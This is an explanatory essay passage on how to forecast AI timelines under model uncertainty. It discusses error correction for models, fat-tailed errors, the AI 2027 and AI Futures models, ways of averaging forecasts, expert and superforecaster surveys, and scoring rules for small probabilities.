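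The correction always moves the model's figure towards the fallback, so it can also lower a probability. If the model had given 60% and her fallback were 20%, she would end up at 48%. Ord and colleagues were mainly interested in tiny probabilities, which almost any fallback would raise. In their example, a report gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. Her probability should be just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

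### Where the other two numbers come from

The forecaster does better to include the 70% and the 30%, even though she guessed both and only the 5% comes from the model. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to have accurate values for these terms, but if she leaves them out, she is treating the model as certainly sound, which is a worse guess than 70%.

She can also set limits on her probability without an estimate for the case where the model is wrong. If she trusts the model at 70%, her probability must be between 3.5% and 33.5%, because the missing estimate can't be below zero or above 100%. Ord and colleagues used a limit of this kind to criticise a safety report on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments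 that looked this good had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought nobody had given a good reason to put it that low.

Past errors provide some evidence about how far to trust an argument. Ord and colleagues split an argument into its background theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the age of the Earth from its heat, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory, but their model did not account for the contribution of one kind of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A forecaster might put a 90% probability on her theory of AI progress being adequate, 80% on her model being adequate if the theory is, and 97% on her arithmetic being correct.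 Multiplying these gives a probability of about 70% that the whole argument is sound. The three judgements are still rough, but a critic can dispute each one separately.

A separate argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that all the arguments for it are unsound. If two arguments each have a 30% chance of being unsound, and their flaws are unrelated, there is a 9% chance that both are unsound. This helps less with AI timelines, because different arguments can fail for the same reason. For example, a forecaster could extrapolate both test scores and AI companies' revenue, but a collapse in investment would probably break both trends.

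### Estimated inputs and fat tails

Even when a model has the right form, large errors are more likely than they look, because the forecaster usually has to estimate the model's inputs. Suppose she has forecast the dates of four AI milestones. Two came early, by one month and five months, and two came late, by one month and three months. Her typical error is √((1 + 25 + 1 + 9)/4), or 3 months. If her errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of exactly 3 months, there is only a 0.3% chance that her next forecast will be off by more than nine months.

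But four errors can't show that the standard deviation is exactly 3 months. It might be 5, and she may have been lucky. To allow for this, she averages over every possible standard deviation s, giving more weight to the values that fit her record:

f(y) = ∫ h(y | s) p(s | record) ds,

where h is the normal distribution of an error y for a given s. If she starts with no preference about the scale of s, the average is a Student t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, one for each past error. It gives a 4% chance of an error beyond nine months. For an error beyond fifteen months, the chance is about 1 in 130, compared with 1 in 1.7 million under the normal distribution. Most of this extra probability comes from the larger values of s, which her short record doesn't rule out.

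In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) used this result to argue that standard economic analysis could badly underrate climate disasters. The poorer people become, the more an extra unit of consumption is worth to them, and in his model this value grows exponentially as outcomes get worse. The tail of a normal distribution shrinks fast enough to keep the expected value of that extra unit finite, but the tail of a Student t doesn't. The model therefore implies that people today should be willing to give up an unlimited amount of consumption to secure one more unit for the future, however many observations they have. To get a finite answer, Weitzman had to limit how bad a catastrophe could be, and the answer then depended heavily on the limit he chose.

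Economists call this the dismal theorem. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of distribution matters but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The infinite value doesn't affect timelines, since a probability can't be greater than 1, but the fat tails could. BlueSkiesResearch's *Marty Weitzman* (2019) objects to the fat tails too, arguing that Weitzman's mathematics describes repeated draws from a distribution, whereas the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is a single unknown number. Researchers judge the uncertainty in each study from its measurement methods, and the result need not have a fat tail.

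The date of transformative AI is also a single unknown. The Student t calculation therefore applies only if the forecaster thinks her error about that date will resemble her errors about the milestones. If transformative AI is harder to forecast than the milestones, even the 4% is too low.

### The *AI 2027* model

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, shows how much a forecast can depend on its model's structure. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. The team also published a model that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", roughly an AI that does the programming for AI research better and faster than the best human engineers.

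The model extended METR's time horizons along an exponential curve, like METR's own, and along a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 60 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, which is less than five years however large n is.

| Doublings needed | Every doubling takes six months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
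|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 months | 39 months |
| 20 | 120 months | 53 months |
| 30 | 180 months | 57 months |

Starting from a horizon about a thousand times shorter adds ten doublings. That always adds five years on the exponential curve, but on the other curve, going from 20 doublings to 30 adds less than five months.

This insensitivity to the starting point is one of the main objections to the model in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the blogger titotal (2025). If a forecast hardly changes when the model starts from AI a thousand times less capable than today's, the date comes mostly from the assumed curve. Before people base decisions on a model, titotal wants it to have a strong conceptual justification or a good match to existing data.

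*The practical value of flawed models*, a response to titotal's critique, calls the critique phenomenal. The responder had already tried the simulation code and set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because the curve looked suspicious, but had missed several of the other problems titotal found.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before it came out, agreed with parts of it and released an updated model in June 2025. titotal thought most of the objections still applied. Lifland replied that the model was imperfect but the "least bad" one available, and that publishing it let other people see and criticise the team's reasoning. This is a good reason to publish the model, but the least bad model could still deserve very little trust.

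The team justifies the curve by arguing that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so the time horizon must at some point become infinite. That is a reason to expect growth to speed up eventually, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has already started, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before instead of 2% less.

### What moved the forecast

In December 2025 AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario, replaced its model with a new one. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) still starts from METR's trend, but it allows for slower growth in compute and for AI speeding up AI research. Users can choose whether doublings get easier or harder, and the model runs many simulations with different inputs. Its main milestone for timelines is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace an AI project's entire coding staff.

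With median inputs, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the new one predicted 2032. The team attributed most of the change to better modelling of how AI automates AI research. It also said that improving the model had changed its views more than new evidence had.

In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder then moved back from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. One reason was a switch to METR's January test suite, which gave a shorter doubling time for the same AI systems, so part of what looked like new data was a change in measurement. A later update from the AI Futures Project shortened the timelines slightly, and the team felt somewhat more confident because both its model and its evidence had improved.

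New data can also move a forecast a long way without any change in the model. Tom Davidson's original inputs to his Full Takeoff Model gave a date of 2040 for AGI. The AI Futures Project reports that compute and algorithms then improved faster than he expected, and that with updated inputs the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Lifland adjusts his forecasts for model error. With his inputs, the December model gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but his own median was mid-2032, mainly because of unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He moved the 90th percentile much further, from 2062 to 2085. He had similarly moved the *AI 2027* model's median for a superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, and in December he was glad he had. But he was judging that adjustment by a newer model, since nobody yet knew the actual date.

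For takeoff, Lifland adjusted in the other direction. He raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on designing and making hardware. Kokotajlo wasn't sure which way to adjust the timelines and mostly kept the model's answer, although he trusted the model less on takeoff. These were informal judgements, and neither forecaster gave a probability that the model was sound.

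More data won't necessarily narrow such a forecast. The AI Futures Project said it expected another year of data to reduce its uncertainty on average. But if automation came to look further away, the uncertainty might increase, because compute and the research workforce are likely to grow more slowly in later years, which would spread the possible dates over a longer period.

### Averaging models that disagree

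Suppose transformative AI has a 1% chance of arriving by 2032 under one model and a 50% chance under another. The arithmetic mean is 25.5%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of 1/99 × 1, or about 0.1. That converts to a probability of about 9%.

If the forecaster thinks one of the models is right and each is equally likely to be, she should use the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. This is the formula from Ord and colleagues with P(A) set to one half. For timelines, she should average the models' probabilities for each date, not their median dates. If one model gives 80% by 2035 and the other gives 10%, the average is 45% by 2035.

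Choosing between the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds can change a decision. In an example from the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, the chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, and each is equally likely. A win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The arithmetic mean is 25%, which implies an average gain of $5. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%, which implies an average loss of $11. Someone who took many bets of this kind would gain about $5 per bet, in line with the arithmetic mean.

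The geometric mean of odds makes more sense for combining the opinions of equally well-informed people when nobody thinks that exactly one of them has the true probability. It treats a move from 1% to 0.1% as a large change, though such a move barely affects the arithmetic mean. It also gives the same answer whether the forecaster combines the opinions before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose she sees a result that is four times as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2032 as if it isn't. This multiplies everyone's odds by four, and the combined odds too, which raises her 9% to about 29%.

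With the arithmetic mean, she also has to change how much she trusts each model. After the same result, the models' probabilities rise to 4% and 80%, which average 42%. But the second model gave the result a higher probability than the first did, so she should raise its weight from 50% to 71%, which makes the correct probability 58%.

One disadvantage of the geometric method is that a single extreme opinion can dominate the result. If one person says 50% and another says one in a million, the combined probability is only 0.1%, and if anyone says zero, the combined probability is zero.

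### Bates and the 1.6% estimate

The choice of average matters a great deal in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates's essay for a forecasting contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. Bates estimated the chance that an out-of-control AGI would permanently disempower humanity, assuming that someone builds AGI. The essay is about risk rather than timelines, but the choice of average can affect any forecast that multiplies the probabilities of several uncertain steps.

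Bates adapted six steps from a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The steps include strong incentives to build AGI and difficulty in making it safe, and the catastrophe happens only if all six occur. Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each step given the earlier ones. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% probability of the catastrophe.

He then ran 5,000 simulations, each using one randomly chosen answer to every question. The risk was below 3% in about half of them and at least 50% in about one in twenty. The geometric mean of the odds gave his headline figure of 1.6%. Bates explains that the risk drops because high answers can't make up for a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% for the last step can't raise that.

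This is true, but it doesn't mean that uncertainty makes the catastrophe less likely. Suppose there are two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 3% or 33%. Each step averages 18%, and multiplying the two averages gives 3.24%. The four possible products are 0.09%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 10.89%, which also average 3.24%. The result falls to about 1% only if we take the geometric mean of the odds. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk* noted that the arithmetic mean of Bates's simulations was 9.65%. One of them also noticed that the survey averages behind the 18.7% were themselves geometric means of odds, and that arithmetic means would have been lower.

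Another commenter showed that the 1.6% can't be a fair betting price if we accept the simulations. The simulations gave a 7.6% chance of living in a world where the risk is above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability.

Bates replied that he cared more about the whole distribution than any average. He compared it to buying a house that has a 50% chance of catching fire each year if a bad electrician wired it and a 1% chance otherwise. The owner can't decide what to do from the average risk, so she should find out who did the wiring. This is a good reason to investigate which steps are most uncertain. But if the owner had to buy insurance before finding out, a fair price would still depend on the arithmetic mean.

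Bates also kept the model's structure fixed, as he acknowledged. Commenters objected that a model in which every step has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen will tend to give low probabilities. If six steps each have an independent 60% chance of going wrong, the chance that all of them do is 4.7%, but if any one of them were enough for a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be 99.6%.

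Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a different model, in which humanity has several layers of protection against AI. He argues that someone with no idea whether each layer will hold should give disaster a higher probability than first seems right, because of how the layers are related. For example, four layers that each have a 50% chance of failing will all fail about 6% of the time if they are independent, but 50% of the time if a single cause decides whether they all hold.

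### Leaving room for something else

A forecaster who averages several models still assumes that at least one of them is adequate. She can drop this assumption by giving some probability to a catch-all hypothesis that something not on her list will determine the date.

Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age shows why a forecaster might want to reserve some probability for her model being wrong. He calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion. Averaging his model with others based on the physics of the time would not have helped much if they all left out radioactive heat. He could have reserved 10% for "something else", but he still wouldn't have known which ages to spread it over.

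The catch-all is also hard to update. Suppose the forecaster gives 50% to one model, 40% to another and 10% to "something else". She then sees a result that had a 10% chance under the first model and a 30% chance under the second. To revise her weights, she needs to know how likely the result was under "something else", but she hasn't said what that is. If she picks 2%, the catch-all falls to about 1%, and if she picks 100%, it rises to about 37%. She can still reasonably raise it when all her models keep making bad predictions, but no formula determines by how much.

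Past error rates don't settle the size of the catch-all either. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets. A timelines model has something in common with both papers and spreadsheets, and many of the spreadsheet errors may have been harmless. These rates also cover mistakes that somebody found, while the catch-all has to include factors that nobody has thought of yet.

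The probability reserved for the catch-all often makes little difference to estimates near the middle of the range. Suppose a forecaster's models together give 40% by 2035, and her fallback for "something else" is 20%. Reserving 5% for the catch-all gives 39%, and reserving 30% gives 34%. But if the models give only 1% by 2028 and the fallback is 10%, the same two choices give 1.5% and 3.7%. The second estimate is more than twice the first, which matters to someone planning for very early arrival, and the forecaster would have little evidence for choosing between them.

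## How have experts' estimates held up when compared and tested?

A forecaster with little evidence of how far to trust her models can look at what other informed people expect. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, would exist by some point between 2040 and 2050. Later groups have given median dates from 2042 to 2116 for similar-sounding thresholds. Before using any of these dates, the forecaster needs to know why they differ and how accurate earlier estimates were.

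### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). As Hadshar describes in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 169 people spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks and the developments that might lead to them. Eighty were superforecasters, who had excellent records on shorter-range questions in earlier tournaments. The other 89 were experts, some on AI and others on subjects such as nuclear weapons or biological risks. Participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts as they argued, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well.

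The superforecasters and the experts disagreed more about AI than about anything else. Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose using such numbers in policy, give these estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters', but the AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter of them said 12% or more and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The organisers had offered participants money for persuading others, but they reported that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In a follow-up study, they traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. More discussion would probably not have brought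 the groups to agreement, so anyone who uses the results has to decide which group to believe.

The gap was smaller for dates. One question asked when a single "advanced AI" system would pass a two-hour Turing test against determined judges, answer expert questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. Another asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed.

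| Median forecast | Superforecasters | All experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |
| 90% interval for that date | 2035–2120 | 2029–2097 |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom says AGI exists by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% |

The groups' median estimates for advanced AI are fourteen years apart, but their intervals overlap by more than sixty years. Quoting only the medians would make the groups look more opposed than they were.

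### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other participants' forecasts. The idea is that if everyone else is trying hard to find the right answer, and a forecaster has no special insight into how they think, her best guess about their forecasts is her own best estimate of the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the method has worked in some settings. For forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, it did as well as ordinary scoring.

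They doubt that it works for AI extinction, because more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth when there is so little evidence. Forecasters may also find it easier to predict each other by repeating a figure they all know. Suppose everyone privately believes the risk is 1% but expects the others to say 3%, the median last time. Each then earns the most by saying 3%. The same would be true of any figure everyone expected, so agreement in a later tournament might only show that people had read the results of this one.

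Forecasters in the XPT don't seem to have simply copied each other, since its two groups stayed far apart. But Hadshar reports that during the tournament the standard deviation of median dates for advanced AI fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts. The superforecasters may have learned from each other or just moved towards the answer they expected from the group, and the data don't show which. The increase among AI experts is weaker evidence, because only nine of them answered the question and one or two could have caused it.

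### The same people, asked again

After the tournament, the organisers surveyed participants on the probability of AGI by 2070, with no rewards for accuracy. They defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace all human labour or that transforms the world about as much, which is close to Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. The superforecasters who responded gave a median of 13%. In the tournament, their median date for advanced AI had been 2060, so most of them evidently thought a system could pass the tournament's tests long before AI could replace human labour.

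The survey used "transformative AI" to mean something else, a year in which world output exceeds its previous record by more than 15%. The superforecasters gave that a 3.8% chance of happening by 2070. A journalist could accurately report that they gave transformative AI a 13% chance or a 4% chance, depending on whose definition the journalist used.

Some of the answers also seem inconsistent. The survey asked about the same 15% jump in output by 2100, which must be at least as likely as a jump by 2070. The superforecasters' median for 2100 was 3%. The experts' median was 10% for 2100 but 16% for 2070. The experts' median could fall only if some of them gave the later date a lower probability, or if different sets of experts answered the two questions.

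People also sounded more confident when they responded to a statement than when they gave a probability. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of 50% or more, but about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years, a deadline only two years later. Among experts, the shares were 36% and 61%. Perhaps some people agree with a statement even when they think it is only quite possible.

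### Tasks, occupations and dates

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has repeated its survey several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, answered by 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. They were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

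Some questions were about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much higher threshold than Müller and Bostrom's. The researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Other questions were about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave that a 50% chance by 2116.

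An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers expected machines to reach the occupation threshold 69 years after the task threshold. Sarma and colleagues point out that full automation of labour also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but the survey asked when occupations would become fully automatable and told people to ignore adoption. Some may have considered adoption anyway. The wording of the occupation questions may also have contributed, because they started with particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. People who have just imagined a machine performing surgery may find "every occupation" harder to picture than "every task".

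AI Impacts also varied the form of its questions. It gave some people a probability and asked for the year, and gave others a number of years and asked for the probability. A coherent person would give the same distribution either way, but people's answers tend to imply later dates when they are asked for probabilities. For example, a researcher might say that high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance by 2045. Asked for probabilities instead, he might say 30% by 2043 and 60% by 2063, which puts the 50% date at about 2056. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing can move a date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

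AI Impacts combines both kinds of answer by turning each person's few numbers into a full distribution and then averaging the distributions. There are several reasonable ways to do each step. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced a new analysis by Tom Adamczewski, with code that anyone can use to try other methods on the same answers.

These problems affect comparisons between surveys less than they affect any single date. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that its questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. Changes over time therefore mostly reflect changes in opinion or in who answered. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of a fourth survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

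| Survey | 50% date for high-level machine intelligence | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

All three changes brought the date closer. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, three would still go the same way a quarter of the time, so the shared direction is only weak evidence that researchers may keep reacting too slowly. Anyone who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. The size of the change between 2022 and 2023, when the date moved twelve years closer in about a year, is stronger evidence of surprise.

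The 2024 survey put the automation of all occupations at 2098, so the gap between tasks and occupations had narrowed but was still 56 years. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10%. People usually answer such questions in round numbers, so a few changed answers can produce a rise this large. For example, if slightly less than half of a group says 10% or more, the median can be 5% until a few more people say 10%. The average, 18.3%, was much higher because some researchers gave very large probabilities.

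### Who answers

AI Impacts sent its 2024 survey to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (about 10%). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The results could mislead if the researchers who replied had unusual views. For example, if 30% of all the researchers expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040 and were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they would make up 46% of the respondents.

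Grace and colleagues looked for this kind of bias in the 2023 survey and found that most groups replied at similar rates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace argues that people underestimate how robust the methodology is, perhaps partly because she and her colleagues described it too briefly. Similar response rates are evidence against bias from characteristics that AI Impacts could observe, such as a person's field, but within each field, the people most interested in AI's future may still have been the most willing to respond.

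The survey probably also misses many people who know the newest systems best. AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less in the journals and conferences it uses. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic survey comparing the company's staff with American adults, suggests how much this could matter. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then.

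The Forecasting Research Institute has found a smaller gap in the same direction between the public and independent experts. In surveys for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the public expected less progress than experts did on 71% of questions, according to Portfolio.hu. Experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median estimate was 10%. The median expert expected far less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did.

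In these comparisons, people closer to the technology expect it to advance faster. They may know more, because they have seen unreleased models and used AI heavily in their own work. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often go into AI research because they believe it can change the world, and then work among others who agree. Someone with both inside knowledge and a reason to be optimistic can be right about next year's models and still be too confident about 2030.

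### The spread in 2026

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among its panel's experts and 2047 among superforecasters. An AI system counts as AGI only if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree it has arrived by then.

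If the experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and an even chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, they give it only about a 40% chance by 2050. (This is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't always multiply neatly.)

Forecasters on Metaculus give much earlier dates. In July 2026, they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and about 1,900 the second. To count as the first general AI system, an AI must pass a long Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, among other tasks. It doesn't have to outperform top professionals in every office job, so a forecaster could accept both 2032 for Metaculus's question and 2050 for the panel's without contradicting themselves.

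The definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Anyone can join Metaculus, and some XPT participants thought its forecasts about AI were too optimistic. Hadshar records that in October 2022 Metaculus forecasts put weakly general AI in 2028 and the stronger kind in 2040. By July 2026 the date for the stronger kind had moved eight years earlier, but the date for the weaker kind was still 2028. How much opinion seems to have changed therefore depends on which question a reader follows.

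### Forecasts that people have checked

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012) examines 95 predictions, going back to 1950, that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 16 to 25 years away, whenever the prediction was made. Experts' dates were similar to other people's, and the predictions that had already failed were similar to those that hadn't yet come due. This is a good reason not to trust a confident date just because an expert gives it. But many of the predictions were one person's remark with no probability attached, so they are weak evidence about whether a large group's distribution is well calibrated.

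More recent forecasts allow a better test. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute checked the XPT's short-range questions. Four of them concerned AI's results in tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. These are the average probabilities that each group had given in 2022 to results at least as good as those that AI achieved by the summer of 2025:

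| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that if we trust any of the XPT's numbers, we should trust the superforecasters', because past research found that people trained in forecasting outperform specialists, but on these four questions the specialists did better. The same improvement in language models raised all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones. Over all the short-range questions, which also covered subjects such as climate and nuclear weapons,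 the two groups were about equally accurate.

Experts may still be underestimating progress. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest the median forecast from its newer expert panel is substantially too low. This is a reason to raise forecasts of test scores. Timelines should change less, because a forecaster who underestimates scores on mathematics tests may also think those tests reveal more about the economy than they do.

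### From short-range skill to long-range skill

A good record on one-year questions may not carry over to forecasts for 2050. Few long-range forecasts are old enough to score. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, and his colleagues studied some in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), using forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster with the length of the forecast on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

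Short-range skill is therefore some evidence of long-range skill on the same subject. But Tetlock and his colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance. Most borders stay where they are for 25 years, so someone who predicts no change will usually be right. AI abilities have changed a lot in three years, so the results for borders and nuclear weapons may overstate how well experts can forecast AI.

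A short-range record also can't show which of two long-range views is more accurate if both predict the same things in the short run. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 60% chance by 2040 and another gives it 15%, but both give next year's milestones the same probabilities. Their scores will be identical until their short-range forecasts differ. If the first then gives each of ten independent milestones an 80% chance, the second gives each a 60% chance, and all ten happen, the results favour the first by a factor of (0.8/0.6)¹⁰, or about 18. So forecasters who want their long-range views tested should state what those views imply for the next year or two.

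The XPT gave little sign that short-range results would settle its main disagreement. The Institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on questions about the following three years and their estimates of the long-run risk from AI.

### Detecting a forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor use two imaginary forecasters to support their claim that scoring rules rarely detect people who exaggerate tiny risks. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G also knows it but never reports less than 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster answers a different set of questions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each must make before F has a 95% chance of the better average score.

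G's reports are worse only for events with p below the floor, ε = 0.01. Averaged over all events, the penalty for this under the logarithmic score is

∫₀^ε [p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))] dp ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025.

Under the Brier score it is

∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3, or about 0.00000033.

Luck affects the scores far more. Even for F, the variance of a single score is 1/4 under the logarithmic rule and 7/180 under the Brier rule. If each forecaster answers N separate questions, the difference between their averages has a variance of 2σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of one score. For F to come out ahead 95% of the time, the average penalty d has to be 1.645 standard deviations, so

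N = 1.645² × 2σ²/d².

This gives about 2.2 billion forecasts for the logarithmic score and 1.9 trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor give roughly 100 million and 1 trillion. Their Brier figure has the right order of magnitude, but their logarithmic figure is about twenty times too low. They worked out that N grows as 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score as ε shrinks, but left out the constant factor. Including it makes their argument slightly stronger.

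But most of that luck comes from giving F and G different questions. If they answer the same ones, they report the same number for 99% of events, and their scores can differ only on events with p below 1%. The variance of the difference between their scores on one event then falls to about ε²/4 for the logarithmic rule and ε⁴/3 for the Brier rule, and this replaces 2σ² in the formula.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
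|---|---|---|
| Forecasts each, different events | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Forecasts each, same events | About 110,000 | About 80,000 |

So a fair comparison needs roughly 100,000 questions under either rule. Of 100,000 events, about 1,000 would have a true probability below 1%, and only about five of those would happen. Someone who answered one question a day would need nearly 300 years. With a floor of 0.1% instead of 1%, the number of questions needed rises a hundredfold, to about ten million.

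A test made up only of rare events would need just 1,000 or so questions with true probabilities below 1%, because the other 99,000 don't help detect G's flaw. Larger exaggerations are even easier to detect. Suppose two forecasters predict 160 independent events that each have a 0.38% chance of happening. One always says 0.38% and the other always says 3%, like the two medians for AI extinction. The first has about a 98% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. The XPT's disagreement would therefore be quite easy to settle with 160 comparable risks to observe, but there aren't that many.

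Narayanan and Kapoor also think scoring rules push uncertain forecasters towards high estimates, because the logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty for a mistaken 0%. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Both rules give her the best expected score if she reports the average, 0.505%, which is about fifty times her lower figure. The average is also her fair betting price, so I don't think the rules are inflating her estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer a figure closer to the median of her range, but someone who had to insure against the event would lose money by using a lower number.

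Exaggerated small probabilities are hard to detect, which matters most for the earliest dates in a timeline forecast. A forecaster's record on questions with probabilities around 30% gives almost no evidence about whether her 1% for transformative AI by 2028 should have been 0.1%.

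## Should the estimate be one distribution or a set of them?

A forecaster who has little reason to prefer 1% to 0.1% could report the whole range instead of picking a number in it. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns that shows why this might be reasonable. The first urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second holds 100 balls, all red or black, in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing red from the first urn is 50%. Many people would also say 50% for the second, because they know nothing that favours either colour.

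Yet many people would rather bet on the known urn than the mystery urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. No probabilities can explain this, because red and black from the mystery urn would each need a probability below 50%, but the two must add up to 100%.

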